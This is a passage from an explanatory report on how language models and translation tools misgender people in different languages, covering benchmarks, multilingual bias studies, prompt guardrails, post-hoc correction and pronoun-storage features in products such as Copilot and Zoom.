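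The passages cover only men and women. Robinson and colleagues replaced the word "misgendering" with "gender mistranslation" after reviewers' comments, and they warn against using the test to measure harm to nonbinary people. The test also can't detect gender assumptions, because the person's gender is known in every passage.

mGeNTE, a test by Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, does include such sentences. It has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for translation from English into each of four languages: Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half state a gender ("the Commissioner ... he") and half don't ("Pensioners are in favour ..."). A good translation keeps the gender where the English has one and is otherwise neutral, as in German *die Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement") instead of *die Rentner*.

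Neutral translations can't be scored against a single correct answer. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences, all three chose the same wording only 9% to 15% of the time. Savoldi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge the translations, with instructions to consider social gender and ignore grammatical gender. *Le persone pensionate* ("the retired people") counts as neutral, for example, even though all three words are grammatically feminine. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 92% of 1,000 translations, but model judges agree with people much less on some other tasks.

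Savoldi and colleagues asked five open models to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it. The models labelled most sentences correctly, but after writing "neutral" they often produced a gendered translation, in many settings more than half the time. Detailed guidelines in the prompt helped, especially with larger models. An analysis of the best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, indicates that its labels depended mainly on the instructions and on whether words like "he" or "her" were present, which is much easier to detect than whom those words refer to.

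mGeNTE is stricter than the definition of misgendering because its judge counts a masculine generic as an error whenever the English gives no gender. Most of the gendered words in that half of the collection are masculine plurals such as "citizens" and "colleagues", so a low score shows that a model relies on the masculine generic, which is a different fault from calling a particular woman "he". The judge also accepts neutral wording in every case, so the test can't detect a model that avoids gendered words only for transgender people.

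Neither test shows whether a model confuses two people. Robinson and colleagues allowed only one person of known gender in the passages they score automatically, and Savoldi and colleagues edited their sentences so that everyone mentioned needs the same form. This makes scoring reliable but leaves out the situation in which *GRUFF* found the most errors.

### What testing only in English misses

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compared English with four other languages. Eight models answered questions about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria. They also wrote scripts and other media about a person doing each one, from prompts meant to leave the person's gender open. The table gives the share of men in the answers and in the written media. A script without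 one clearly male or female main character counts as half male.

| Country | Language | Direct answers | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Hindi | 51% | 84% |
| Nigeria | Yoruba | 39% | 72% |
| Kenya | Swahili | 47% | 62% |
| Nigeria | Hausa | 41% | 50% |
| India | English | 47% | 51% |
| Nigeria | English | 43% | 51% |
| Kenya | English | 45% | 51% |
| United States | English | 41% | 51% |

In Hindi, most of the models' main characters are men, but a developer who tested only in English would conclude that the models write about men and women equally often. The models' direct answers don't reveal the imbalance either, since they stay close to what 695 people in the four countries said in a survey.

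These figures show which gender a model uses more often when either would be correct. They don't measure misgendering, because the characters are invented. A model that makes 84% of its Hindi characters men probably also tends to use masculine verbs for a real person when it has no information about their gender, though the study didn't test that.

It was hard to keep the prompts equivalent across the five languages. The sample Hindi prompt is for a script in which a person is "shown" as a doctor. The Hindi word for "person", *vyakti*, is a masculine noun, so "shown" takes the masculine form *dikhāyā gayā*, which may have made models more likely to write about men. The sample Hausa prompt is about "some Nigerians" working as doctors, and the plural makes a single main character less likely, which could explain why the Hausa results were balanced. In Yoruba, the word for "cook" was confused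 with the word for "police officer".

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The share of men in the English scripts is 51.3% for all four countries, which would be unlikely if each country had its own set of scripts. Also, people checked the automatic labels by reading the scripts in English translation. Yoruba and Swahili pronouns don't distinguish men from women, so a "he" in the translation may have come from the translator. The difference between Hindi and English is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but they make the exact figures for each language less certain than they appear in the table.

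### Choosing languages by their grammar

No developer can test every language, so it would help to know which grammars create the most risk of misgendering. The number of genders a language has in *WALS* is a poor guide. Swahili is listed as having five or more, but none of them distinguishes women from men.

A common alternative, which Rescigno and colleagues take from a 2018 European Parliament report, sorts languages into three classes. Genderless languages, such as Finnish, have no gender in nouns or pronouns. Natural gender languages, such as English and Swedish, have mostly genderless nouns but separate pronouns for men and women. Grammatical gender languages, such as Italian and Polish, also have gendered nouns, and other words must agree with them. The classes roughly predict how much gender a translator has to add.

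But they are too coarse for choosing test languages, as this comparison shows. The last three columns list the words that usually depend on a person's gender.

| Language | Genders | Class | Speaker | Listener | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | none | genderless | none | none | none |
| Swahili | many, none for men or women | fits none well | none | none | none |
| English | three, in pronouns only | natural | none | none | pronouns |
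| Icelandic | three | grammatical | adjectives | adjectives | pronouns, adjectives, few nouns |
| Hindi | two | grammatical | verbs, some adjectives | verbs, some adjectives | verbs, some adjectives, some nouns |
| Spanish | two | grammatical | adjectives | adjectives | pronouns, adjectives, nouns |
| Hebrew | two | grammatical | verbs, adjectives | pronouns, verbs, adjectives | pronouns, verbs, adjectives, nouns |

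Hindi and Icelandic belong to the same class of languages as Spanish, but they need different tests. Testing third-person pronouns or paired job titles would work in Spanish. The pronoun test would find no errors in Hindi, where misgendering of a third party occurs only in other words, and the job-title test would fail in Icelandic.

Even closely related languages in one class differ in how often they mark gender. Savoldi and colleagues' annotators marked every gendered word in the standard translations of English sentences that don't specify gender. Dividing their totals by the 750 sentences for each language gives 2.9 gendered words per sentence in Italian, 2.6 in Spanish, 2.3 in Greek and 1.8 in German. The German figure is low partly because German articles and adjectives have the same plural form for every gender. The sentences weren't identical in all four languages, so small differences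 mean little. The count also doesn't fully predict errors, since models did worse in Greek than in Spanish.

The language index that Gygax and colleagues published in 2019 is more detailed. It has five groups instead of three, including separate groups for languages that combine grammatical and natural gender and for genderless languages with a few traces of gender. For each language, it also records how words for people are formed, whether masculine forms serve as generics, and where words for women and men are asymmetrical. This makes it the most useful of the three for deciding how to score masculine generics. But Gygax and colleagues designed it for research on how readers perceive women and men, while a developer needs to know when a writer has to choose a gendered form.

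Four features predict that better than any overall class:

- whether the grammar separates men from women at all, which rules out Swahili noun classes
- whether words agree with the speaker and the listener as well as third parties, which determines whether a chatbot can misgender its user
- whether nouns for people come in masculine and feminine pairs
- whether the language has an ordinary neutral wording for the same idea.

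A model has to choose a gender only when the language offers no neutral wording. A model writing Polish can often replace the gendered "I found" with the neutral "I think", and writers of English can nearly always use "they". Misgendering may be less likely in a language with many gendered words and easy ways to avoid them than in one with few gendered words and no neutral alternative.

A language's grammar determines where a model has to mark gender, but not which gender it will use. Pronouns and verbs in Yoruba and Swahili don't distinguish men from women, yet the models still made most of their characters men. The test languages should therefore include some like these, where errors will appear in names, titles and kinship terms, and in translations into other languages. The selection should also reflect how many people use the product in each language.

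### A checklist for a new language

1. Have native speakers list the words that change with the gender of the speaker, the listener and third parties, including titles, kinship terms and polite particles.
2. Have them write the test sentences, and check that the prompts don't contain a gendered form or change one person into several.
3. Keep sentences that state a person's gender or pronouns apart from those that don't, and report gender mistakes and gender assumptions separately.
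4. Score what a word conveys about the person, so that *la persona* counts as neutral, and decide beforehand how to treat masculine generics.
5. Include texts about two people, and people whose name or noun suggests a different gender from their pronouns.
6. Ask nonbinary speakers of the language which forms they use, and test those forms, including the avoidance of pronouns.
7. Publish the result for each language along with the number of items behind it.

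## Reducing misgendering language by language

To avoid misgendering people in English, a developer can tell a chatbot to write "they" when it doesn't know someone's gender. That instruction is unnecessary in Turkish, which uses the pronoun *o* for everyone. It is hard to follow in Polish, because "wrote" is *napisał* for a man and *napisała* for a woman, and no neutral form is in common use. Sitaram and colleagues therefore prepared separate instructions for 42 languages and dialects and measured how they changed machine-written meeting summaries.

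### Instructions for 42 languages

The team started with a style guide for each language. Ten native speakers rated each guide, and the team revised the guides into guardrails, meaning instructions in a model's prompt on how to handle gender in one language. A developer can add a guardrail to an existing product, or correct a bad one, without retraining the model.

The native speakers rated the Welsh guide 4.8 out of 5 on average, the German guide 3.7 and the Hebrew guide 3.4. These averages don't show how much the speakers disagreed, since a 3.4 could come from six ratings of 5 and four of 1, or from ten middling ratings. In German, part of the disagreement was about the gender star, which the official spelling rules leave out. Hebrew has no neutral form of address to recommend, so any advice has to favour one imperfect solution over another.

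The German guardrail has to get the model to write sentences with the neutral nouns that the speakers prefer. In an invented transcript, Kim Weber runs a project and nobody mentions Kim's gender. Without guidance, the model might write *Der Projektleiter schickt die Zahlen* ("The project manager will send the figures"), and most readers would take Kim to be a man. With a neutral noun, the sentence becomes *Die Projektleitung schickt die Zahlen*, literally "The project management will send the figures".

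The next sentence is harder because *Projektleitung* is grammatically feminine. The matching pronoun is *sie*, which readers will understand as "she" once they connect it with Kim. The model can avoid this by repeating Kim's name. If a colleague in the transcript calls Kim *unsere Projektleiterin* ("our project manager", feminine), that indicates Kim's gender, and the model can use feminine forms. A good guardrail therefore has to cover nouns, pronouns and whether the person's gender is known.

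### What changed in the summaries

GPT-4o summarised 20 invented meetings in each language, with and without the guardrail, and people rated the summaries in 27 of the languages. With the guardrail, the share of summaries that assumed someone's gender fell from 70% to 24%, and the share that got a stated gender wrong fell from 26% to 14%. Raters didn't think the guardrail made the summaries worse.

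The first drop may be larger than a developer would see in an ordinary product, because the instruction to specify every participant's gender probably raised the starting figure of 70%. Even with the guardrails, about one in four summaries contained an assumption about gender.

Mistakes fell less than assumptions, and in only about half the languages. This makes sense because the two errors have different causes. An instruction to leave the gender open, with an example of how to do so, can stop a model from assuming one. Mistakes happen when the transcript indicates the gender but the model fails to use that information, perhaps because it confused two speakers. An instruction about wording won't help it tell them apart, though it may reduce mistakes by leading the model to write fewer gendered words.

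Raters saw slightly more mistakes with the guardrails in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian. With only 20 meetings per language, one summary changes the error rate by five percentage points. At the average rates, about five of a language's 20 summaries would contain a mistake without the guardrail and about three with it, and chance could easily produce or reverse a difference that small. The four increases are weak evidence that those guardrails made things worse, and a small decrease in another language is equally weak evidence that its guardrail worked. The overall decrease is more reliable because it combines hundreds of summaries.

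Hungarian is a surprising entry on that list because its pronouns and verbs don't mark gender. A Hungarian summary can misgender someone only through a noun, a title or an explicit statement. The prompt asked for explicit statements, so some of these mistakes may have occurred in the list of participants.

The study also tested only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, on invented meetings, and it included no Bantu language. Only 2% of the participants were nonbinary, which, at ten speakers per language, averages one nonbinary speaker for every five languages. So in most languages, the people who judged whether a guide was appropriate probably didn't include anyone who needs a neutral form for themselves. They could rate a guide highly even if it recommended forms that nonbinary speakers dislike.

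### When a model does the checking

Hiring raters for 42 languages is expensive, so Sitaram and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the summaries. On gender mistakes, it barely agreed with the human raters, with a kappa of 0.14. Kappa measures how much more often two judges agree than they would by chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

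Kappa can be low even when the raters and the model agree on most summaries. Suppose each finds mistakes in 20% of summaries. If the model picked its 20% at random, the two would still agree on 68% of summaries, mostly ones that neither had flagged. With a kappa of 0.14, they would agree on only about 72%.

Model judges do better on some related tasks. When Savoldi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether translations were gender-neutral, it usually agreed with people, but it only had to judge single sentences. To find a gender mistake in a summary, a judge has to work out whom each gendered word refers to and then search a whole transcript for that person's gender. In the summary study, GPT-4o had written the summaries it judged, so it may have repeated its own misreadings of the transcripts. Its instructions were also narrower than the team's definitions and didn't properly cover nonbinary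 participants.

For the 15 languages without human ratings, there is therefore little reliable evidence on whether the guardrails reduced mistakes.

### Finding and correcting errors afterwards

Another approach is to let the model write and then check the text. In *MisgenderMender*, Hossain and colleagues first asked 33 gender-diverse adults in the United States whether they wanted software to do this. About a quarter had been misgendered in AI-generated text. More than three quarters wanted software to detect misgendering wherever it occurred. About two thirds wanted automatic correction in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media, because some thought editing people's posts would violate the posters' freedom of speech.

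Some respondents wanted software only to detect misgendering, so that they could read the original and interpret it themselves. Others wanted it to hide deliberate misgendering and correct the accidental kind. Their requests for language models were to check the output before showing it, use names or "they" where necessary, include neopronouns in training, and be open about failures.

Respondents also worried about the record of people's gender and pronouns that correction requires, because somebody could use it to find and target them. They worried that correcting a hostile person's words could make that person look like an ally, and that an overly strict filter could censor posts by gender-diverse people. Some doubted that any system could represent something as fluid as their own preferences.

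Hossain and colleagues then tested whether software could detect misgendering in their collection of texts about public figures. They gave GPT-4 each person's name, gender identity and pronouns, along with five worked examples. The table shows its precision (the share of flagged texts that did misgender someone), its recall (the share of misgendering texts that it flagged) and its F1 score, which combines the two.

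| Source | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 80.5 | 90.6 | 85.3 |
| Posts on X | 53.5 | 75.3 | 62.6 |
| Machine-written texts | 42.7 | 80.6 | 55.9 |

The result in the last row matters most to a developer who wants to check a chatbot's output, and it is poor. GPT-4 flagged nearly 500 of the 1,032 machine-written texts, almost 300 of them wrongly. It judged 67.5% of the texts correctly, whereas a program that never flagged anything would have judged 74.5% correctly. The researchers had deliberately chosen prompts that would produce tricky sentences, such as ones reporting a belief the writer no longer held. Ordinary chatbot text should be easier to judge, and newer models may do better.

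Correcting misgendering was easier than detecting it. Given only texts that misgendered someone, GPT-4 removed the misgendering 97% of the time and made unnecessary changes 4.6% of the time. A program that replaced words from a list removed it 78.7% of the time and made unnecessary changes 28.1% of the time. A list isn't enough. For example, one text said that some people might think of Andreja Pejić, who uses feminine terms, as a man, and that the writer disagreed. The program changed "man" to "woman", which made the writer deny that she was a woman.

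GPT-4 rarely made unnecessary edits, but they could be drastic. In one case, a model prompted about the actor Elliot Page had written a sentence about a missionary born in 1846. GPT-4 kept the year of birth and added a sentence about Page's film career.

The 97% figure also depends on people finding the errors first. If GPT-4 had corrected everything it flagged, more than half of the machine-written texts it edited would have needed no correction. The tests covered single sentences in English about people who use "he", "she" or "they". In Polish or Hebrew, correcting one noun can require changes to the adjectives and verbs that agree with it, and missing one of them leaves a sentence that is ungrammatical and still misgenders the person.

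### Training instead of instructing

Guardrails only help if the model can follow them. The Polish study *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* compared written guidelines with extra training on examples. The models had to rewrite Polish texts that use masculine forms for everybody. For example, a model might change *szli*, the masculine form of "they walked", to *szli i szły*, which adds the form used for groups of women.

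The researchers used F1 to score the words each model introduced against those human editors chose. The table gives the results for Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters.

| Version of the model | No guidelines | Guidelines in Polish | Guidelines in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| After extra training | 68.7 | 41.2 | 59.0 |

Guidelines alone achieved almost nothing, and they made the trained model worse. The scoring exaggerates the original model's failure because it gave no credit for good neutral wordings that neither editor had thought of, but the gap between 3 and 69 is too large for this to be the main explanation. GPT-4o is much more capable than Bielik-11B, which may be why it could follow the guardrails, and a developer using a small model on a phone can't assume that model will follow them too.

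Training has its own drawback, since the model learns whatever the examples contain. Nearly 78% of the changes in the Polish examples paired masculine and feminine forms. The researchers left out nonbinary forms because Polish hasn't yet standardised any. The trained model should mention women more often, but it has learned no new way to refer to a nonbinary person. Changing its output later would mean writing new examples and retraining it, whereas a developer can rewrite a guardrail in an afternoon.

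### Showing both translations

Translation programs can avoid choosing a gender by showing two versions. Google Translate used to translate the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" with "he" and the Turkish for "he/she is a nurse" with "she". In 2018, Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* announced that the program would give both feminine and masculine versions when translating Turkish sentences into English, and single English words into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

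In June 2026, Google Translate offered both feminine and masculine translations of single words in several languages, according to Google's help page. It still did so for short phrases and sentences in fewer languages. Google also warns that the program sometimes shows only one version when several would be correct.

Two versions are more informative than one for someone reading about a stranger, because they show that the original didn't specify a gender. They are less useful when a program has to produce one finished text, such as a subtitle or a letter. Some sentences also have more than two versions. The sentence about a speaker, a listener and a doctor has eight in Hebrew. In 2024, Apple published research aimed at generating all the grammatically correct alternatives in five language pairs, but a user would still have to choose among them.

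Google labels its two translations "feminine" and "masculine", so a nonbinary person translating "I am a nurse" would find no neutral form. A third version would help in languages with an established neutral wording, but it would increase the number of gender combinations for a sentence about three people from eight to 27.

### Asking the user

A program can ask the user which version is right instead of showing them all. DeepL, a German translation company, does this in a feature called Clarify, which also asks about idioms, dates and other ambiguities. In *How we made Clarify*, the designers say complaints about gender were one reason they built it, since translating "doctor" from English into German often means choosing a gender.

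The main difficulty was avoiding too many questions, so the designers grouped them to keep users from having to say repeatedly whether the same lawyer was male or female. They also cut the time needed to produce the questions from 20 seconds in the first prototype to about two in the finished version. One of the engineers, a native German speaker, found that the questions revealed gender problems that even a native speaker could overlook.

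Asking the user which gender to use works best when the user knows the people in the text, as with a letter to a colleague. Someone translating a contract may not know whether the lawyer in it is a woman. If the program requires an answer, the user will guess, and the guess will look like a fact in the finished translation. The question can also misgender people if the only answers are "male" and "female", so it needs options for neutral wording and "I don't know".

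As of May 2026, DeepL's *Clarify* page described the feature only for translation between English and German. Translating the sentence about the speaker, the listener and the doctor into Hebrew would require three questions, one about each person's gender.

### Storing pronouns

A workplace tool can look up a colleague's pronouns instead of asking, as Microsoft's assistant Copilot does in meeting recaps. According to Microsoft's help page in September 2026, employees whose organisation has turned the feature on can enter up to 60 characters in a pronoun field, which leaves room for neopronouns or several sets of pronouns. If the field is empty, Copilot uses the person's name or "they", so employees don't have to disclose their pronouns to stop it from guessing them.

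Disclosure is still the main risk for those who fill in the pronoun field. Everyone with an account in the organisation, including guests, can see the pronouns, and an employee can't hide them from particular people. Microsoft advises transgender and nonbinary staff to consider local laws and norms before using the field. A person who is out to a few trusted colleagues but not to a client with a guest account has to accept the wrong pronoun or tell everyone. Hossain and colleagues' respondents asked for settings that vary with the context, which this design can't provide.

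Copilot starts using a new pronoun within minutes, or in rare cases days. It doesn't change text it has already written, so recaps from before a person's transition keep the former pronouns unless somebody edits them.

Zoom's experience shows that storing pronouns doesn't ensure that a model uses them. In a November 2023 thread on Zoom's user forum, *Pronouns in Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summary*, sandrineg (2023) asked the company to use the pronouns in people's profiles or always use neutral ones. The next month, an employee replied that summaries would now use the pronouns in a participant's profile, and "they" for anyone who had given none.

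Several users disliked the new default because "they" made it hard to tell whether a summary referred to one person or several, a real problem in meeting notes. One wanted the program to guess from names, arguing that this works for 99.9% of people. Another replied that the program kept misgendering Ray, the head of her company, even though Ray's profile said "she/her".

Later replies from Zoom contradicted the first. In May 2025 a user quoted the support team as saying that the model chooses the pronouns itself when a profile has none. Another user reported that summaries called her "he" although she had saved "she/her" months earlier (CharlieW, 2025, *Pronouns still incorrect*). In December 2025 an employee told her that the program didn't automatically apply saved pronouns, and suggested putting them in her display name and checking summaries before sharing them. In January 2026 a man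 who had saved "he/him" was still being called "she".

Forum complaints can't show how often this happens, because people whose summaries are correct have no reason to post. As of August 2026, Georgetown University's *FAQ (Zoom AI Companion)* also called the program's handling of pronouns "not reliable", but still advised people to set theirs.

Stored pronouns are much less useful outside English. The Hindi pronoun *vah* is the same for everyone, so a model can't use it to choose the verb's gender. The Turkish pronoun *o* doesn't help either when a program translates a sentence about someone into Hebrew. Entering "they/them" in English doesn't settle which endings a Polish summary should use. For these languages, a profile would have to store the grammatical forms a person wants, possibly different ones for each language.

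Phones and computers already store something similar for their users. Google's *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender* explains how an Android app can save a user's choice of feminine, masculine or neuter. In French, the app can then write *Vous êtes abonnée* ("You are subscribed") to users who chose feminine and *Vous êtes abonné* to those who chose masculine. Everyone else sees *Abonnement activé* ("Subscription enabled"), which doesn't mark the user's gender but sounds less personal. Apple's *Change Language & Region settings on Mac* describes a similar setting, which users can share with all their apps.

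A chatbot that used such a setting would no longer have to guess how to address a user in Hebrew or Polish. But the setting wouldn't help with other people the user mentions, and the "neutral" option works only if the developer can find neutral wording, which is easier for a fixed message like the French one than for an open-ended conversation.

### Neutral wording by default

Neutral wording is the simplest default because it requires no database and no questions. Professional translators can usually find a neutral wording, but it may change the meaning. In one English sentence from Savoldi and colleagues' collection, pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law. The neutral Spanish translation begins *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). This avoids the masculine article *los*, but it turns a statement about pensioners in general into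 one about some of them.

Neutral wording can also be unnecessary. Where the English referred to a European commissioner as "he", a neutral German version used *das Kommissionsmitglied* ("the member of the Commission") and then the pronoun *es* ("it"). The German is grammatical, and the translators wrote it because the collection needed a neutral version of every sentence. But it would be clumsy as a default for a man whose gender is known, and it would also deny a transgender man the pronoun "he" if he had asked for it.

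When developers try to stop a speech model from judging people by their voice, the model may no longer recognise a speaker's gender and may pick pronouns arbitrarily. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) includes a test for this, in which researchers play a model a recording whose words contain no gendered pronouns and ask it to describe the speaker's voice. They then record whether the answer mostly uses "he", "she", neutral "they" or no pronoun. This lets them distinguish a model that has learned to leave gender open, by using "they" or no pronoun, from one that guesses between "he" and "she" at random.

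### Which remedy fails where

The table compares the remedies by the languages and situations that suit them.

| Remedy | Works best for | Fails for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | capable models, unknown gender | small models, texts where people are easily confused | false confidence in languages nobody checked |
| Correction afterwards | English sentences with a known error | long texts, languages with much agreement | damage to correct text |
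| Both translations | short texts about one person | several people, finished documents | no form for nonbinary people |
| Asking the user | people the user knows | strangers, long texts in Hebrew or Polish | guesses that look like facts |
| Stored pronouns | English | Hindi and Turkish pronouns, Polish verbs | outing |
| Stored form of address | users of Hebrew, Polish or French | anyone else in the text | no neutral sentence available |
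| Neutral wording | English, Turkish, Swahili | Polish past tense, Hebrew address | vagueness, ignoring a stated gender |

In Hebrew, a product would need several of these at once. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has to tell a patient, "I have checked, you are next, and your doctor has arrived." The developer can decide in advance which forms the chatbot uses for itself. The chatbot can use the patient's stored form of address to choose the right "you". The clinic can ask its doctors which forms they want. If a doctor hasn't answered, the chatbot can give the doctor's name and room number and leave out "has arrived", because the written verb would show a gender.

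Turkish needs none of this for the original message, since "I", "you" and the verbs do not change with gender. The clinic would still have to store the information if it offered the message in other languages. A translation program cannot determine the doctor's gender from the Turkish sentence alone, so it needs the stored forms along with the text.
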